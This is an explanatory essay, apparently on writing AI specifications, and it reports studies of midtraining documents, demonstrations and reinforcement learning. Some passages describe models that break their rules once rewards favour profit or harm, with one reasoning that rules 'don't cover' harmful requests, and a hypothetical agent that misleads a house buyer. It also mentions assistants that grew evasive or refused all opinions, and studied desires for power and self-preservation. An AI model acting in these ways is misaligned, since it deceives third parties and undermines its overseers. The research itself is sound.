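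The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. On cases that turned on the other two, the documents raised GLM's score from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The share of the remaining gap that the documents closed is

(score with documents − score without) / (100% − score without)

which is about 42% for GLM and 15% for Gemma. Reading about an undemonstrated clause clearly helped, but both models still broke it in about half the cases or more.

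Part of this improvement came from worked cases in the documents, which evidently taught the models more than general descriptions of the rules did. About half of the charter documents worked through a specific case, such as a memo correcting a clerk who had skipped the deferral count. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two undemonstrated clauses with general descriptions of the same length, the improvement shrank in both models. In an experiment with Gemma 3 12B that used ambiguous demonstrations, the documents raised charter-following from 22% to 65% with worked cases, but only to 37% when the worked cases for all seven clauses were removed.

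Baines and colleagues trained models on documents describing eight unusual rules of an invented programming language, Python 4, and on demonstrations that used four of them. Training on the demonstrations made the models less likely to use the other four. After 1,024 examples, the largest model's use of the demonstrated rules had risen from 76% to 91%, while its use of the others had fallen from 75% to 50%. The demonstrations didn't contradict the other rules, but they may have taught the model that Python 4 is ordinary Python with four changes.

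### Reinforcement learning, and the limits of the experiment

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents. To get a model that could reason, the researchers added the weight changes from midtraining to a finished version of Gemma 4. After ambiguous demonstrations, the version with charter documents followed the charter in 40% of conflicts, and the control did in 20%. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases without written reasoning, the difference was 8 percentage points, and both versions usually chose profit. With written reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that appeared only in the midtraining data, but then picked the most profitable crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

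Reinforcement learning did not always have this effect. A reasoning version of Gemma trained on Python 4 used the undemonstrated rules more often as training went on, but only up to about 20% of the time, while its use of the demonstrated rules rose above 70%.

These results come from a few model families, mostly with one training run per condition, and the ordinary training process was much shorter than a leading developer's. The charter is also an arbitrary procedure, unlike most of what a specification contains. Pretraining gives a model little help in memorising an order of tie-breakers, but pretraining data includes a great deal about honesty. The experiment is therefore a harsh test of whether documents can transmit familiar values, but a reasonable test for a specification's unusual clauses and exceptions.

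Baines and colleagues also checked whether documents change what a model learns from demonstrations, or simply have an effect of their own. They repeated an experiment in which demonstrations taught models to prefer certain cheeses, while documents attributed the preference either to affordability or to support for America. For some trait T, such as favouring American products, the test is whether

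T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

is above zero. Across six models and two traits, it was clearly above zero in six cases, marginally so in one and not distinguishable from zero in five. The claim that documents guide the interpretation of later data therefore holds for some models and some traits, but not reliably.

### Four ways to fill a gap

In a new situation, a model could fall back on habits from pretraining, copy the nearest case in its alignment data, act as the character that training selected, or reason from the specification's text. These approaches can lead to different actions.

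Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse to write false letters to landlords, to write honest ones, and to help plan surprise parties. The model now works as an agent that answers email for someone selling a house. A buyer asks whether the house is damp. It is, and the seller tells the model to reply that the walls were painted in the spring, which is true but will mislead the buyer.

| How the model fills the gap | What it probably does |
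|---|---|
| Pretraining habits | Writes a sales email, with the fresh paint and some praise for the light |
| Nearest covered case | Sends the sentence as instructed, because every letter it learned to refuse contained a false statement |
| Selected character | Acts like a decent estate agent, leaving out the paint and suggesting a survey without mentioning the damp |
| Reasoning from the specification | Tells the seller that the reply would deceive the buyer, and asks for permission to mention the damp |

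The specification forbids helping to deceive a third party, and the reason for that rule applies here because the buyer cannot object to something they don't know about. Only the last response fully satisfies the specification. A test with an outright lie would make these possibilities harder to tell apart, since at least three of them would probably lead to a refusal.

There is evidence for all four. Tice and colleagues found that tendencies from pretraining persisted after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and that models exposed to more text about well-behaved AI did better than models with post-training alone. In the dispatch task, the GLM model trained on unrelated documents chose profit in 55% of conflicts, although its demonstrations had not favoured profit over the charter. But OpenAI found that, in tests very unlike the midtraining documents, further reinforcement learning mattered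 more than the expectations those documents had created.

A model's tendency to respond as it was trained to is easiest to see when it is explicitly told to do something else. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 requests that go against the habits of fine-tuning data, such as giving advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or deliberately answering a simple question wrongly. On the English requests, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-235B scored 40%, and the version trained to reason before answering scored 54%. Reasoning seems to help a model depart from its usual responses, although the reasoning version did worse on three of the eight types of request.

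It is also hard to predict which case a model will treat as the nearest. Between a yellow gem and a red line, the maze agent treated the gem as closer to a yellow line, but a developer might have guessed the red line. A language model could likewise treat the email about damp as property marketing, a letter to a landlord or a customer service message, with different consequences in each case.

The best evidence that training selects a character is that a trait can spread far beyond its training data. This happened with insecure code and with the good traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained, which also persisted under adversarial pressure. The dispatch experiments support this account less. Adding lines to the demonstrations to present the assistant as an AI dispatch clerk had little effect, even when those lines mentioned the charter. This may be because the charter-following clerk appeared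 only in the midtraining documents, whereas pretraining text is full of honest professionals and villains.

### When the model reasons from the text

To reason from the specification in an unforeseen case, a model needs to have the text available and apply it fairly. Baines and colleagues found that reminding trained Gemma models to follow the charter by name did not significantly improve the models' choices, but putting the full charter in the prompt helped.

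Developers can train a model to apply written principles in general, rather than one particular set. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) pairs each training prompt with a constitution drawn at random from a large pool, so that the model can't succeed by memorising one set of rules. The trained model then follows new principles supplied when it is used. This suggests that a developer could put unusual clauses in the prompt instead of relying on training to instil them, though the prompt would be longer.

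A model can also reason that a rule does not apply to a request. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained an open model from OpenAI on a constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rule against causing harm. The constitution slowed this training but did not prevent it, and mostly changed how the model justified what it did. In 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for a copy that received the same rewards but never learned the constitution.

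Three versions of the constitution, which gave different reasons for the rules or none, produced similar results, and reminding the model of its constitution did not restore its refusals. These findings are consistent with the better results from training on reasons, because here the rewards directly opposed the rules. They suggest that reasons give little protection once rewards favour breaking the rules. In the house sale, a model rewarded for pleasing sellers might reason that the buyer can hire a surveyor, so nobody is being deceived.

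### General and specific principles

A specification's author can try to cover unforeseen cases with a general principle or with many specific ones. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. One set of principles targeted five traits that an AI might express: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. The other set consisted of nine variations on doing what is best for humanity. A language model labelled the same pairs of responses using each set, and the researchers trained preference models on the labels. Any difference between these preference models therefore came from the principles.

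On nine tests of related traits, the general principles did somewhat worse overall than the specific ones, though nearly as well for some traits. They did worst on self-identity, where the model preferred the safer answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu's team suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. But the general principles were better than the specific ones at identifying ordinary harmful responses, which neither set had targeted. A general principle seems to affect a wider range of situations, but to have less effect where it is unclear how the principle applies.

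Model size also mattered. The general principles worked well on the nine traits when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, but not when it had 52 billion or fewer. The labels were the same for every size, so the smaller models must have had trouble learning what the labels had in common. Smaller models have improved greatly since 2023 and might now succeed, but general principles will still be harder for a model to learn than specific rules.

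Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. When they included data on helpfulness, the assistant was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on a longer constitution, and it expressed much less desire for power. An assistant trained without that data became evasive as training continued. Both versions also became neutral on almost everything. When asked whether a country should welcome immigrants, they gave no opinion, although none of the nine principles called for political neutrality.

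The researchers warn that a general principle can lead to "unpredictable failure modes". They also point out that it leaves the interpretation to the AI, and that this interpretation presumably depends in some complex way on the pretraining data. A developer who writes "do what's best for humanity" is in effect leaving the model to fill in the rest of the specification. The researchers' tests mainly measured what the models said, and the dispatch experiments show how far that can differ from what a model does.

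Legal theorists have long argued about the same choice. Caputo cites H.L.A. Hart's view that anyone who makes rules for the future faces "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Whoever wrote the clause on deception may not have imagined an AI agent selling a house, and may not have decided how loyal the agent should be to the seller. More careful drafting can't fully solve the second problem, because the writer has no settled intention to express.

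Caputo compares Constitutional AI to Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which judges interpret past decisions in light of principles, and case-based methods to Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. Roughly, a model that reasons from its specification resembles Dworkin's judge, and one that follows the nearest covered case resembles Sunstein's. Courts use both methods. Judges use principles to decide which similarities between cases matter, and past decisions limit what they can claim a principle means.

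Judges also publish reasons, which guide later courts. A model's answer to a hard case doesn't affect later conversations unless the developer adds the case to the training data or the specification. A developer who collected such cases, decided them and recorded the reasons would build something like case law, and the specification would become more precise where real use had shown it to be vague.

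### Advice for specification writers

The most useful demonstrations are those where the intended rule and a plausible rival lead to different actions. To find them, a developer can list simpler rules that would explain the existing data and look for a case that separates each from the clause. For the clause on deceiving third parties, the list might begin like this:

| Rival rule | A case that separates it from the clause | What the clause requires |
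|---|---|---|
| Refuse what is illegal | The reply about the damp house, if the law allows it | Decline to send it |
| Refuse whatever involves money or landlords | An honest letter about a tenant's salary | Write it |
| Refuse all deception | A surprise party | Help |
| Refuse when a request contains the word "fake" | A fake letter as a prop in a play | Write it |
| Refuse unless the user is in trouble | The false salary letter, for a tenant about to lose their home | Decline, and look for honest ways to help |

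In the dispatch task, 164 separating cases changed most of the models' choices, so a developer may not need many. The cases should vary, though, because the maze agent relied on location until the cheese appeared over a wide area. If every case concerned a house sale, the model might learn a rule about house sales.

Contradictory examples do the most damage when they occur among these same cases. Suppose a dataset contains 9,900 ordinary landlord letters and 100 separating cases, and a labeller decides 60 of the 100 by the wrong rule. The dataset is 99.4% correct, but most of its evidence about which rule to follow supports the wrong one. When Baines and colleagues mixed ambiguous demonstrations with equal numbers favouring the charter and favouring profit, most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared. Spot checks on a random sample will rarely find these errors, so developers should check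 the separating cases individually. They should also look for separating cases in data that other teams produced for other purposes, such as conversations that reward a model for pleasing customers.

A specification should also state which clause takes priority when two conflict. The dispatch charter gives exactly one answer whenever any crew qualifies, because its tie-breakers have a fixed order. Most real specifications cannot be that precise, but they can settle the conflicts their authors foresee, such as whether loyalty to a seller ever justifies misleading a buyer. Defining where an exception ends may also leave less room for the kind of reasoning that Khursheed and colleagues observed. However, a priority that appears only in the text is a clause without demonstrations, so the important priorities need demonstrations too.

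Finally, developers should test undemonstrated clauses by observing what the model does. They could keep one clause out of all the demonstrations and compare the finished model with a control that never saw the clause in any document. Without the control, a score of 53% could mean that the model had learned a good deal or nothing at all. The tests should make the clause hard to follow, since a model may follow it only when doing so is easy. Developers should also repeat the tests after each later stage of training. For the surprise-party exception, they would ask both models to help plan parties that involve misleading the guest of honour, and count how often each one helps.
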